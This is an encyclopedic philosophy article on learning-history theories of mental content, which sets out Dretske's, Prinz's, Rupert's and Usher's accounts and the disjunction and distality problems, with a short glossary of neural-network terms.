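# Learning-history theories of mental content: Dretske, Prinz, Rupert and Usher

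## The problem of choosing among a representation's causes

Learning-history theories of mental content are attempts to explain what a mental representation is about by what caused it while the thinker was acquiring it, or over the thinker's life so far. A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something, and in this literature it is usually the firing of a neuron or group of neurons. Its content is what it stands for. For a representation of dogs, the content that matters here is its extension, the things it applies to. Philosophers call each occurrence of a representation a token, or a tokening.

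These theories belong to a larger family, the causal theories of content. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces their recent history to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who was dissatisfied with the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. A portrait and its sitter also resemble each other, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Causation handles both cases better than resemblance does. But the camera and the person who pressed the shutter also helped cause the photograph, so a causal theory has to say what is special about Judy's role. Most of the work on causal theories since then has tried to do this.

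The philosopher Jerry Fodor named the simplest causal theory the crude causal theory, mainly to give himself a starting point for a better one. According to Cummins's chapter *Covariance II*, on this theory a token of a representation denotes whatever caused it, and the representation as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. Suppose a neural pattern, R, fires when its owner sees a dog. Dogs cause R, so R means dog. But R also fires when a fox crosses the far end of a field at dusk. LSD, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might set it off too. And whenever a dog causes R, it does so through reflected light and a pattern of stimulation on the retina, which are also causes of R. The crude theory gives no basis for choosing the dog over these other causes.

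### Rival causes and successive links

The fox and the retinal pattern raise different problems. When a fox causes R to fire and no dog is near, the natural verdict is that R's owner has made a mistake. But on a crude causal theory, R's content ought to be dog-or-fox, since both dogs and foxes cause R. A fox is a dog-or-fox, so the token is true. This is the disjunction problem. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, pressed it against Stampe and Dretske in terms of correlation. If dogs cause 90% of R's tokens and foxes cause the other 10%, then a token of R goes with a dog 90% of the time and with a dog-or-fox every time. A theory on which R represents whatever its tokens correlate with best, in this sense, implies that R represents dog-or-fox.

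Cummins argues that we cannot exclude foxes from R's content by saying that they do not *reliably* cause R. A fox at the same distance and in the same light would cause R again, so one can always find a reliable cause by describing the case in enough detail. Some mistakes are reliable even without that detail, as when a person regularly takes shrews for mice. Cummins concludes, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

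A theory of mental content must allow for misrepresentation because beliefs can be false. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, and smoke without fire would not mean fire. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it leaves no room for falsehood. Beliefs are more like sentences. "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and so does the belief. Fodor shows how easily a causal theory loses this feature. If a state of affairs S caused a representation R, then S obtained. If S is also R's truth condition, then R is true. So a theory that takes a token's truth condition to be its actual cause can assign a token only a truth condition that is met. Error also helps explain what people do. Someone who whistles to a fox and calls "here, boy" does so because they take it for a dog, and a belief that it was a dog or a fox would not explain the whistling.

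In *Disjunction and Distality*, the philosophers Roche and Sober accept that a theory may imply that some types of belief are never false, but they reject any theory that implies that no belief could be false. The disjunction problem is slightly wider than the problem of false belief, as Adams and Aizawa point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. A person who thinks of dogs on hearing the question about Fido has made no mistake, but a causal theorist still has to explain why the question is not part of what R means.

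The retinal pattern raises the distality problem, which some writers call the stopping problem. Here the candidates do not compete to set R off. They do it together, one after another. Roche and Sober draw the situation as a chain, in which X is the content that a good theory ought to deliver:

distal cause → X → proximal cause → representation

In the running example the distal cause might be a neighbour opening a gate. X is the dog's being in the field, the proximal cause is the pattern on the retina, and the representation is R. Each arrow stands for causation. The disjunction problem enters their diagram as an arrow of another sort, a logical one, from X up to "X or Y": if there is a dog in the field, it follows that there is a dog or a fox in the field, and it follows at the same moment. Roche and Sober therefore call the disjunction problem synchronic, a choice between candidates that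 hold at one time, and the distality problem diachronic, a choice between earlier and later stages of one process. A theorist can miss X in either direction along the chain, although the usual failure is to stop too soon, at the retina. (With hearing it would be the eardrum, or one of the small bones of the middle ear.)

Solving one problem need not solve the other. Suppose that R's owner always sees in good daylight, meets no foxes and never makes a mistake. There is then no temptation to say that R means "dog or fox", but every token of R is still caused by both a dog and a retinal pattern. Conversely, a theorist might establish that R is about some animal in the field and have no way to settle which kind. Roche and Sober object to any theory on which all perceptual beliefs are about retinal states, though they allow that some beliefs are, as some of an eye doctor's presumably are. They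 call solving both problems at once "the hard problem", and none of the eight basic probabilistic theories they examine, nor any of 240 combinations of them, solves it.

The two problems sometimes overlap. The candidate content *dog-looking thing* resembles a disjunction because it covers dogs, stuffed dogs and foxes at dusk, and a dog-looking thing is out in the field at the same moment as the dog. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, nonetheless treat such contents for R as a failure of distality, though they grant that the label does not fit every case. The classification matters little, as long as a theorist who has ruled out the retina does not treat the problem as solved.

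### The ban on intentions

Causal theorists do not let themselves use a teacher's intentions to choose among a representation's causes. A parent who points at dogs and says "dog" intends the child to learn *dog*, with foxes and retinal patterns left out, but the naturalistic constraint bars a theory of content from appealing to that intention. Fodor states the constraint as a schema, "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C may contain no semantic words, such as "means" or "true", and no intentional ones, which are words for states that are themselves about something, such as beliefs and intentions. The purpose of the constraint is to show how aboutness could arise in a world of physical causes. The parent's intention is already about dogs, so a theory that appealed to it would still have to explain how that intention came to be about dogs.

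A causal theorist can't explain mental content the way Paul Grice explains linguistic meaning. For Grice, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be a good account of language, but it takes the content of the speaker's intentions for granted, and the content of mental states is what the causal theorist is trying to explain. Social convention can't explain mental content either. People have agreed that "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop, but infants seem to have mental representations before they understand any language.

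The constraint rules out appeals to a device's users as well as to teachers. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people could use it to measure either. It is a thermometer because they use it to measure temperature. A theorist who claims that R has the *function* of detecting dogs must therefore explain functions without appealing to anyone's purposes.

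Avoiding semantic terms is not enough, and Cummins has a good objection to Fodor on this point. If a cat once caused a "cat" token through some mechanism M, whatever it is, we can say that a cat will cause such a token whenever M operates in similar circumstances. This condition uses no semantic terms, but it explains nothing about representation. A satisfactory condition must also help explain why the favoured cause is the one that determines what the token represents.

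### Four appeals to history

The four theories are attempts to meet these demands with facts about the past. In all four, some of a representation's causes fix its content because of their place in its history. Other causes can still trigger the representation, but the resulting token is false. This approach is attractive because what a child came across at the age of two, for example, is a matter of fact that one can describe without mentioning meaning.

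The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that a representation gets its content during a learning period, in which it comes to occur only when things of the right kind are present. Errors become possible afterwards. Jesse Prinz holds that a concept refers to the kind of thing that caused the thinker to form it (its incipient cause), so long as things of that kind would also cause it across nearby possible situations. Robert Rupert's best-test theory of 1999 covers only natural kinds, such as species or chemical substances. On this theory, a mental term refers to the kind whose members have been most efficient at triggering it. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), the cognitive scientist Marius Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, a statistic for how strongly two things depend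 on each other.

The four theories form a loose group. Dretske and Prinz give special weight to acquisition. Rupert counts encounters over a whole life, so a dog the thinker meets at forty matters as much as one met at two. Usher's probabilities are not tied to acquisition, and his theory is included mainly because a thinker's actual encounters are an obvious source of such probabilities.

Learning history seems more useful for ruling out foxes than retinal patterns as what R represents. A child could grow up without seeing a fox, but not without retinal patterns, because every dog the child saw affected R through one.

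### Conditional probabilities and screening off

Dretske, Rupert and Usher all state their theories with conditional probabilities, and the direction of the conditioning matters a good deal. The forward probability, P(R|S), is the probability that the representation R occurs given that the stimulus S is present. The backward probability, P(S|R), is the probability that S is present given that R occurs. Suppose that R's owner lives among foxes and that only dogs and foxes ever trigger R.

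| Stimulus | Encounters | Times R fires | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Fox at dusk | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Dog or fox | 250 | 135 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

R is more likely to fire at a dog than at a fox, but when R fires, the animal is more often a fox. The disjunction, "dog or fox", necessarily has the highest backward probability, but its forward probability is an average of the other two, so it is lower than the dog's. Backward probabilities also depend on how many of each animal the owner has met. If the owner had met 20 foxes instead of 200, and R had fired at the same rate, the backward probability of a dog would rise from 0.33 to 0.83, while the forward probability would stay at 0.90. According to Artiga and Sebastián, Dretske requires a backward probability of 1, Rupert compares only forward probabilities, and Usher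 uses both.

These probabilities have to be objective features of the thinker and its surroundings, not degrees of belief. Degrees of belief already have content, so, as Roche and Sober note, a theory of content that relied on them would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

An intermediate cause screens off an earlier cause from an effect when, given whether the intermediate cause is present, the earlier one makes no further difference to the effect's probability. Suppose R fires in 95 of 100 cases where a certain retinal pattern is present, whether a real dog or a cardboard cut-out produced it. When the pattern is absent, R fires in 1 of 100 cases, even if a dog is standing behind the fence. The retinal pattern then screens off the dog from R, since dogs raise the probability of R only by producing the pattern.

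### Terms for neural networks

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, here called a "text token" to distinguish it from the tokens of a representation. Engineers train the model by adjusting its connections until its probabilities fit a very large body of text, the training corpus. A feature is a direction or pattern of activity inside the network that researchers treat as a candidate representation, such as one that is strongly active when the text is about dogs. In a model that takes in only text, the proximal cause of such a feature is a string of text, and any dog is a more distant cause, linked to the text through the person who wrote it.

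## Dretske: content is fixed during a learning period

Fred Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from things that carry information whether or not anybody reads them. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals that left them, and a tree's rings carry information about its age. Dretske hoped to explain mental content in terms of this kind of information. Because such information exists without minds, a theorist can appeal to it without breaking the ban on semantic terms.

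Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure amounts of information. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of the book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Dretske (1983) points out that an amount of information is not a content. One can average the amounts in two messages, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. He kept the theory's use of the probability of a condition at a source, given a signal.

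### A probability of 1

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that an object s has a property F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the reading makes this certain and it was not certain beforehand. The term k looks like a breach of the naturalistic constraint, because knowledge has content. Dretske's answer is that we can apply the same definition to the signals from which the receiver got that knowledge, and so on back until no prior knowledge is left.

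The first half of the definition requires a backward probability of 1, and many neural patterns we would like to call representations of dogs would not meet it. Pattern R in the earlier table, for example, fired at 45 dogs and 90 foxes, so it carries the information that a dog or a fox is present, but not that a dog is present.

Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (at 0.91) and the information that s is G (also at 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, since the probability of both may be lower than 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link meets the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. Dretske wanted to keep what he calls the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of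 a copy carries the same information as the original. He also thought that with any threshold below 1, receiving the information that something is so would not be enough for knowing it. For example, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

One objection is that nothing is ever this certain. The gauge's spring might break, or a prankster might tamper with the wiring. Dretske replies that we can only work out probabilities by holding some background conditions fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. We ignore the chance that the spring will lose its elasticity, much as we ignore dust and air when we call a room empty. He concedes that deciding which conditions are stable enough to ignore is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. His best answer to one of Fodor's objections depends on this concession.

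The dependence must also be lawful. Two rooms may happen to be at the same temperature all year, but a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would give the same reading if the other room went cold.

Information of this kind cannot be false, because if r makes it certain that s is F, then s is F. Dretske accepted this for information, writing that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs are often false, which would be impossible if their content were simply the information they carried. This is another form of the disjunction problem. Once a fox has triggered R, R can carry at most the information that there is a dog or a fox.

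### How a structure acquires its content

A signal also carries too many pieces of information at once. Anything that carries the information that s is a square carries the information that s is a rectangle and that s is not a circle. To single out one piece, Dretske distinguishes two ways of coding information. As Fodor explains the distinction, a structure codes the information that s is F in *digital* form when this is the most specific information it carries about s. The sentence "That is a robin" codes "robin" digitally, because the other information it carries, such as that the thing is a bird and an animal, follows from its being a robin. A photograph of a robin on a spade does not, because it also carries information about the bird's posture, its size and the spade.

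Dretske equates the step from seeing to believing with the step from analog to digital coding. A person who glances round a crowded room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. The visual experience contains the number along with much else, but nothing has extracted it. Acquiring a concept means acquiring a structure that extracts one piece of information from many different experiences and discards the rest.

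Suppose a two-year-old girl is learning the word "robin" from her father. At first some neural structure in her, again called R, fires at any small bird that hops. When she says "robin" of a nearby bird in good light, he says yes if it is a robin and no if it is a sparrow. His responses gradually weaken the link between sparrows and R and strengthen the link between robins and R, until R fires at robins in all sorts of postures and at nothing else she meets. The probability that a robin is there, given that R fires, is now 1. On Dretske's account, R has thereby acquired the role of carrying the information that something is a robin, and this role fixes its content.

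The next winter a bullfinch, which also has a reddish breast, lands on the hedge at dusk, and R fires. This token of R does not carry the information that there is a robin on the hedge, since there is none. But it belongs to a type that developed through learning to carry that information, so it falsely represents the bullfinch as a robin. (Dretske's own example is a child who has learned "bird" and says it of an airplane.) Dretske compares the case to a map. A patch of blue ink means water because map-makers use it for water, and it still means water when a careless map-maker puts it in a desert. Unlike the ink, the neural structure gets its role from learning rather than convention.

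Correlation during training does not determine content by itself. When a child learns "water" from samples of water, every sample also contains oxygen atoms. Dretske asks which property of the signals caused the child's response, and proposes testing this by offering the child rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child does not say "water", the child was not responding to oxygen.

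Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, objects that this explains how error *occurs* but not how it is *possible*. If a state that represents s as F must carry the information that s is F, then s is F, and no account of learning can change that. This would be right if each token's content were the information that token carried. But Dretske assigns content to the type, according to the information it was developed to carry, and a token can belong to the type without carrying that information. A more serious question is whether the training gave R the role of carrying the information "robin" rather than "robin or bullfinch".

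### No clear end to learning

Fodor raises this question in his 1984 paper, but first he denies that there is any moment at which training in a symbol ends and the learner begins to use it "in earnest". At three, the girl says "robin" hesitantly, then confidently, then calls a bullfinch one, and her father corrects her. At thirty, a friend who watches birds may correct her again. Yet Dretske needs to draw a line somewhere in this history, because R's firing at a bullfinch is part of her training before the line and a false belief after it. Fodor allows that some idealisation might help, but he doubts that it could make the line firm enough to support the distinction between truth and falsity. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds evidence from studies of expertise that people go on getting better at recognising things for decades.

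Dretske can accept that the learning period has no sharp end. Children differ from adults even though no particular day turns a child into an adult. He could accept that some tokens in the middle are neither clearly true nor clearly false. He could also say that learning ends at an observable point, when R begins to guide what the girl does, such as fetching the bird book or calling her father. Cummins describes the 1981 theory in roughly this way, with a system coming to rely on a structure's tokens while conditions are good and continuing to rely on them when conditions are bad.

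The later corrections are harder for Dretske's theory to explain. In 1983 Dretske allowed that a child's first concept may only approximate the adult's, and that further experience brings it closer. This is plausible, but it makes the friend's remark at thirty hard to describe. If the remark is part of further learning, the woman's concept may until then have been a coarser one, something like "small red-breasted bird", in which case she was right to apply it to bullfinches. Most people would say that she was wrong and that her friend corrected her. So Dretske needs to explain how correcting someone's use of a concept they already have differs from changing the concept.

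Cummins observes that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If a period counts as learning only when a structure becomes a perfect indicator during it, there may never have been any learning. The lecture notes *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* make a similar point. Learners make more mistakes than anyone, but Dretske's theory makes error impossible during learning. In reply, the notes suggest that a learner's early mistakes are mismatches between what it does and what would be good for it, which need not involve a representation with a false content. When the girl says "robin" of a sparrow in her first week, she perhaps has no robin concept to misapply. That seems fair for the first week, but it doesn't explain her mistakes later in training, when she can mostly identify robins and Dretske needs her to be perfect.

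### The bullfinch that might have come earlier

Fodor then sets these complaints aside and grants Dretske an error-free training period with a sharp end, marked, say, by a whistle. After the whistle, the girl sees the bullfinch and R fires. But the bullfinch would also have made R fire during training if it had landed on the hedge a month sooner. Dretske's information is a matter of lawful dependence, and laws also apply to cases that never occurred. So the dependence that training established was between R and robins-or-bullfinches. The later token of R is therefore true, and the disjunction problem returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a fox that a student meets just after completing lessons on dogs.

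Fodor supports this by citing Dretske's judgment about an imagined planet. Its inhabitants call two substances "water", H₂O and a different compound, XYZ, and someone there learns the concept from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's concept applies to both substances. Fodor takes this to show that, for Dretske, a concept's content can include causes the learner never encountered, as long as they would have had the same effect.

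Dretske can say more in reply than Fodor allows. Both substances are present on that planet, so the learner might easily have come across the other one, but it does not follow that every possible cause counts. Dretske discusses a similar case in connection with knowledge. A person who sees Jimmy come through the door does not get the information that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin, Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. If there were no twin, the same glimpse would carry the information. By this reasoning, if no bullfinch lives anywhere near the girl's garden, R did carry the information that a robin was there. She can then mistake her first bullfinch for a robin after she moves house. Buckner likewise reads the strict version of Dretske's theory as allowing a representation to be wrong only outside the surroundings in which the thinker acquired it.

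This lets Dretske account for some false beliefs, but far too few, since people take foxes for dogs in the same streets where they learned what a dog was. To explain these mistakes, he must appeal to the conditions in which people learned rather than the places. According to a passage Fodor quotes from the 1981 book, teachers make sure that the signals are strong enough to deliver the information in question. The father taught in daylight, when a bullfinch would not have triggered R. If we hold the daylight fixed, then, a bullfinch at dusk could not have turned up in the training.

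But we then need a reason to hold the daylight fixed. Fodor raises this difficulty against Dennis Stampe, who relied on normal conditions to fix content, and it also applies to Dretske. If R means robin in good conditions, nothing yet follows about what it means in bad ones. One could say that it means robin by day and robin-or-bullfinch at dusk, so that it is true both times. Dretske would answer that a type keeps the content it got in training. But this assumes that training gave R a content for all lighting conditions, when on the present reply it established only a dependence that holds in daylight. Since Dretske has admitted that the choice of fixed conditions is partly pragmatic, a critic may also ask whose purposes guide it. This objection is more serious for the 1981 theory than the lack of a clear end to learning.

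### What the teacher would have corrected

Fodor himself supplies a natural answer to the bullfinch case. If a bullfinch had appeared during training and the girl had said "robin", her father would have corrected her, though he would not have if the bird had been a robin. So robins and bullfinches were not equivalent during training, and we can leave bullfinches out of R's content.

Fodor thinks that neither he nor Dretske can accept this answer. It abandons Dretske's main idea, that the correlation between a symbol and the world determines what the symbol means, and makes the meaning depend instead on the father's intention to reward "robin" only for robins. It also breaks the ban on intentions. Gökel agrees, and thinks Dretske's account of schooling inherently conflicts with naturalism.

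We can state the answer without mentioning intentions. A correction is a physical event in which the father shakes his head and the link between what the girl saw and R gets a little weaker. We can describe his dispositions to shake his head by listing what triggers them, as we would for a machine. But his dispositions are imperfect too. If he also mistakes bullfinches for robins at dusk, he won't correct her when she does. His dispositions then pick out robins and bullfinches-at-dusk, and only his intention picks out robins alone. The dispositional reply therefore works to the extent that the teacher is infallible, and it moves the disjunction problem from the pupil to the teacher.

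A better reply is that learning doesn't require a teacher. Animals learn much of what they know because something hurts or tastes good. A wasp that stings a dog isn't trying to teach it anything, but the dog's later caution still depends on the fact that wasps sting and flies do not. Dretske's later work relies on learning of this kind.

### Recruitment and structuring causes

Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation* made functions central to his account. As Cummins presents it, a state of a device means that w is F if the device has the function of indicating the condition of w, and performs that function partly by being in that state when w is F. A fuel gauge keeps its function when somebody fills the tank with water, so it then misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. The gauge has its function because somebody designed it for that purpose, but neural structures need functions that nobody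 gave them. Dretske looked to learning to supply these functions, and to explain how they could be functions of indicating something beyond the proximal stimulus.

His 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes how learning could supply such functions. The lecture notes summarise the book's example, a creature called Buster who learns to flee from furms, which sting. Before he learns this, Buster has an internal state, C, that tends to occur when a furm is near. C indicates furms only in the way that smoke indicates fire, and it has no particular effect on what he does. After furms sting him, learning connects C to the movements of flight *because* C indicates furms. A state that indicated something harmless would not have acquired that connection. Dretske calls this process recruitment. It gives C the function of indicating furms, and this function gives C its content. If something else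 later triggers C, Buster flees even though no furm is there.

Dretske's account depends on a distinction between *triggering* and *structuring* causes. When someone presses a doorbell and it rings, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than opening the garage. Similarly, when a furm comes near, C triggers Buster's flight, and a physiologist could describe the whole sequence without mentioning what C means. But C produces flight, rather than feeding or sleep, because it indicated furms when Buster was learning. What C indicated is therefore a structuring cause of his behaviour.

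Dretske wanted this result because beliefs are supposed to explain what people do in virtue of what they are about, a concern that has little to do with error. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the glass would break whatever the words of the song meant. If neural states move muscles through their electrical and chemical properties alone, their contents might likewise have no effect on behavior. On the 1988 account the contents do have an effect, since the state C would not be connected to flight if it had not indicated furms.

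Recruitment is also less open to some of Fodor's complaints about the learning period. It doesn't require a teacher, so it doesn't depend on a teacher's intentions. The point at which learning ends matters less, because content depends on the fact that explains a connection, and a connection can form gradually. Another of Fodor's complaints still applies. The theory assigns content only to structures that learning has shaped, so it doesn't explain how innate representations could be false. Dretske could give evolution the role that learning has in Buster's case, but he would then have two theories of content, only one of which concerns the individual's history. The bullfinch objection is the hardest to answer.

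### Determinate content and the possibility of error

Suppose that Buster's surroundings also contain murms, which look like furms but do not sting, and that murms set C off as well. The lecture notes, which here simplify an argument of Cummins's, conclude that C never indicated furms. It indicated furms-or-murms, so learning must have recruited it to indicate furms-or-murms, and C is correct when it fires at a murm. Although only the furms stung, C's indicating furms cannot explain anything if C did not indicate furms. Dretske could say that C would indicate furms alone under ideal conditions. Cummins replies that the functions then add nothing, since covariation under ideal conditions already determines the content, and that nobody has managed to specify those conditions without presupposing content.

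Buckner traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "indicates", which he credits to earlier work by Peter Godfrey-Smith. It can mean perfect correlation, as in Dretske's 1981 account, or something weaker. If indication is perfect, content is determinate, because a state means whatever it was perfectly correlated with while learning recruited it. But this brings back unrealistic assumptions about learning. Animals make mistakes while they learn, they often settle for a rough cue because a better one would take too much effort, and the signals they receive are seldom free of noise and deception. If indication is imperfect, error is possible both during learning and after it, but any neural state is imperfectly correlated with a great many things. In Buckner's example, a state that controls how a bird snaps up its food indicates, to different degrees, houseflies, flies, prey, and small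 dark moving specks. Each of these goes with a reward some of the time, and reinforcement is sensitive only to how often. Nothing in the bird's history seems to single out one of them as the thing the state is supposed to indicate.

The weaker reading is more plausible than this suggests, at least for murms. Suppose that C fires 50 times while Buster is learning, 40 times at furms and 10 times at murms. Its correlation with furms-or-murms is perfect, while its correlation with furms is only 0.8. But if the 40 furms had been murms, nothing would have stung Buster, and C would not have become connected to flight. If the 10 murms had been furms, the connection would probably have formed faster. So the imperfect correlation with furms explains why C was recruited, and the murms only hindered the recruitment. Dretske can therefore exclude murms from the content of C without ideal conditions or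 a teacher, provided that he gives up the requirement that the probability be 1.

This works because furms and murms affect Buster differently. It doesn't help to choose between candidates that always bring the same consequences. If furms are the only things that sting in Buster's world, "furm" and "thing that stings" explain the recruitment equally well. It also helps little with the girl at the window, because a robin and a bullfinch bring her the same reward, apart from what her father says. Recruitment seems better suited to contents such as *danger* and *food* than to contents that identify a species.

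Others have judged the later theory more severely. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater (1990) argues that adding learning to the account of functions still fails to show that the laws of nature permit misrepresentation. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, but he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

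Buckner proposes instead that a representation is about whatever the thinker's learning tends to make it track more accurately over time, as the thinker detects and corrects errors. On this forward-looking theory, the woman whose friend corrects her at thirty was wrong about the bullfinches, provided her ways of noticing and correcting mistakes were already leading her towards robins. Buckner can treat her as mistaken without saying when her learning ended, but the content of her concept at two then depends on where her learning was going to lead.

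## Prinz: a concept refers to the kind of thing that first caused it

Dretske's 1981 theory had trouble excluding bullfinches from the content of the girl's robin concept. Jesse Prinz tries to exclude them by making content depend partly on what actually happened when the concept formed. If a robin was the first bird to trigger the girl's concept, on his theory the concept does not refer to bullfinches, even if a bullfinch could easily have triggered it first.

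Prinz set out the theory in *The Duality of Content* (2000) and again in his 2002 book, *Furnishing the Mind*. The book defends a form of empiricism on which all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations, or combinations of such copies. A 2006 critical notice, also titled *Furnishing the Mind*, points out that one can accept Prinz's account of reference without his empiricism. Some objections to Prinz arise only for someone who holds both views.

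### Two conditions on reference

Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, states the theory as follows. A concept C refers to Xs if and only if

1. an X was the *incipient cause* of C, meaning that an X caused C to form in the first place; and
2. Xs *nomologically covary* with C, meaning that Xs cause tokens of C in all nearby possible worlds where the thinker has C.

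A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and a nearby one differs little from the actual world. For example, trees still trigger the concept TREE in worlds where they are somewhat taller. Prinz sometimes adds "other things being equal" to the covariation condition. Artiga drops the phrase because it may hide an appeal to normal conditions, which was also Dretske's difficulty with daylight. Without some allowance for exceptions, the condition is too strong, because no concept responds to every dog at every distance. The condition is therefore best read as requiring that Xs would *reliably* cause C.

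Covariation in this sense is more like a high forward probability than a high backward one, because it depends only on whether Xs trigger C, not on what else does. If foxes often trigger a dog concept, the concept does not carry information about dogs in Dretske's sense, but dogs can still covary with it. Covariation also does not depend on how many dogs the thinker has met.

Prinz needs both conditions, as the case of water shows. Suppose a girl called Ana forms her concept of water from a glass of tap water. On Twin Earth, an imagined planet, the rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. XYZ would trigger Ana's concept if she came across it. If covariation alone fixed reference, her concept would refer to both H₂O and XYZ. The incipient-cause condition excludes XYZ because she has never encountered it.

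Ana's twin on Twin Earth has perceptual memories that match Ana's, but her concept refers to XYZ. Prinz describes such cases by distinguishing two sorts of content, as Cain explains in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*. The twins' concepts share a *nominal* content, the perceivable properties by which each girl recognises her liquid, but differ in *real* content, the liquid itself. The two conditions are a theory of real content only.

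The incipient cause could not fix reference alone either. Ana drank water, but what she drank was also a liquid, a drink and a cold thing. Prinz calls the difficulty of choosing among these descriptions the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as". Covariation rules out many of them. Most drinks and most cold things do not make Ana think of water, so her concept does not refer to drinks or to cold things. For Prinz, the concept's history then determines which of the remaining candidates it refers to.

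The theory also allows for error. If a glass of gin triggers Ana's water concept at a party years later, that token is false because gin did not cause the concept to form. Even the second token of a concept can be a mistake, so Prinz does not need a learning period in which mistakes are impossible.

### What Prinz takes from Kripke and Dretske

Prinz's emphasis on origins comes partly from Saul Kripke's account of proper names. According to Kripke, somebody introduces a name, perhaps by pointing at a baby, and later speakers refer to the same person because their use of the name goes back to that occasion through a chain of other speakers. The name still refers to that person even if most of what people later believe about him is false. Similarly, Prinz holds that a concept's origin fixes what it refers to, and that the thinker's later mistakes don't change this. But people who name a baby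 intend to name the baby and not its blanket. The ban on intentions prevents Prinz from appealing to such an intention, so he has to use covariation to settle which thing the concept refers to.

Prinz takes from Dretske the idea that a concept's reference depends on a reliable connection with things in the world, and that this connection matters more when the concept is acquired than it does later. He keeps only the beginning of Dretske's learning period.

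In *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), an earlier version of the 2014 paper, Artiga objects that Prinz gives no theoretical or empirical reason for attaching so much importance to the first cause. Prinz could point to his results with XYZ and gin, but these show only that actual encounters matter. A rule that made Ana's concept refer to the kind of clear liquid she encountered most often would exclude XYZ and gin just as well.

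### Semantic markers

When a monarch butterfly first causes someone to form a concept, that concept could refer to at least three things: the butterfly's kind, its orange and black pattern, or that particular insect. Prinz uses three counterfactual tests, which he calls semantic markers, to decide which one it refers to.

- C is a concept of a *kind* if Xs would still cause tokens of C had they looked different.
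- C is a concept of an *appearance* if Xs would not cause tokens of C had they always looked different.
- C is a concept of an *individual* if, were the thinker to meet objects that look exactly like X, at most one of them would cause tokens of C.

Prinz presents the markers as refinements of covariation. Artiga replies that they are new conditions, because covariation concerns only nearby worlds, and a world in which monarchs look quite different may be remote.

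The test for individuals is very demanding, because someone who met ten exact doubles of Barack Obama on ten different days would presumably think of Obama each time. But the test for kinds causes Prinz more trouble. On his theory, a concept is a perceptual representation, which he calls a *proxytype*, that detects things by how they look, sound or feel. The critical notice of *Furnishing the Mind* describes a world where water looks very different and another liquid looks the way water looks here. The other liquid would trigger Ana's proxytype, but water would not. Her concept passes the test for appearances and fails the test for kinds, which is the wrong result for WATER.

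Prinz might answer that in such a world Ana would have formed a different proxytype, suited to how water looks there, and so would still have *a* concept of water. But he would then have to explain what makes two such different representations concepts of the same thing. He can't say that both refer to water, because their reference is what the theory is meant to explain.

### Monarch or butterfly

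The first of Artiga's four objections is that the theory leaves reference indeterminate. Suppose a monarch caused John to form a concept that we would expect to refer only to monarchs. Monarchs are butterflies, so a butterfly also caused it, and whenever a monarch triggers the concept in a nearby world, a butterfly does too. Butterflies therefore seem to meet both conditions, and so do insects and animals. The semantic markers don't help choose between these candidates, since all of them are kinds.

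This objection depends on a weak reading of the covariation condition, on which it is enough that *some* Xs cause C. Prinz must mean something stronger. In a passage that Artiga quotes in the earlier version, Prinz claims that covariation gives the monarch concept monarchs and their mimics as candidates, but not butterflies. That is right if the condition requires Xs *in general* to cause C. Most butterflies do not make John think of monarchs. (Prinz says that covariation excludes retinal images as well, which is more doubtful.)

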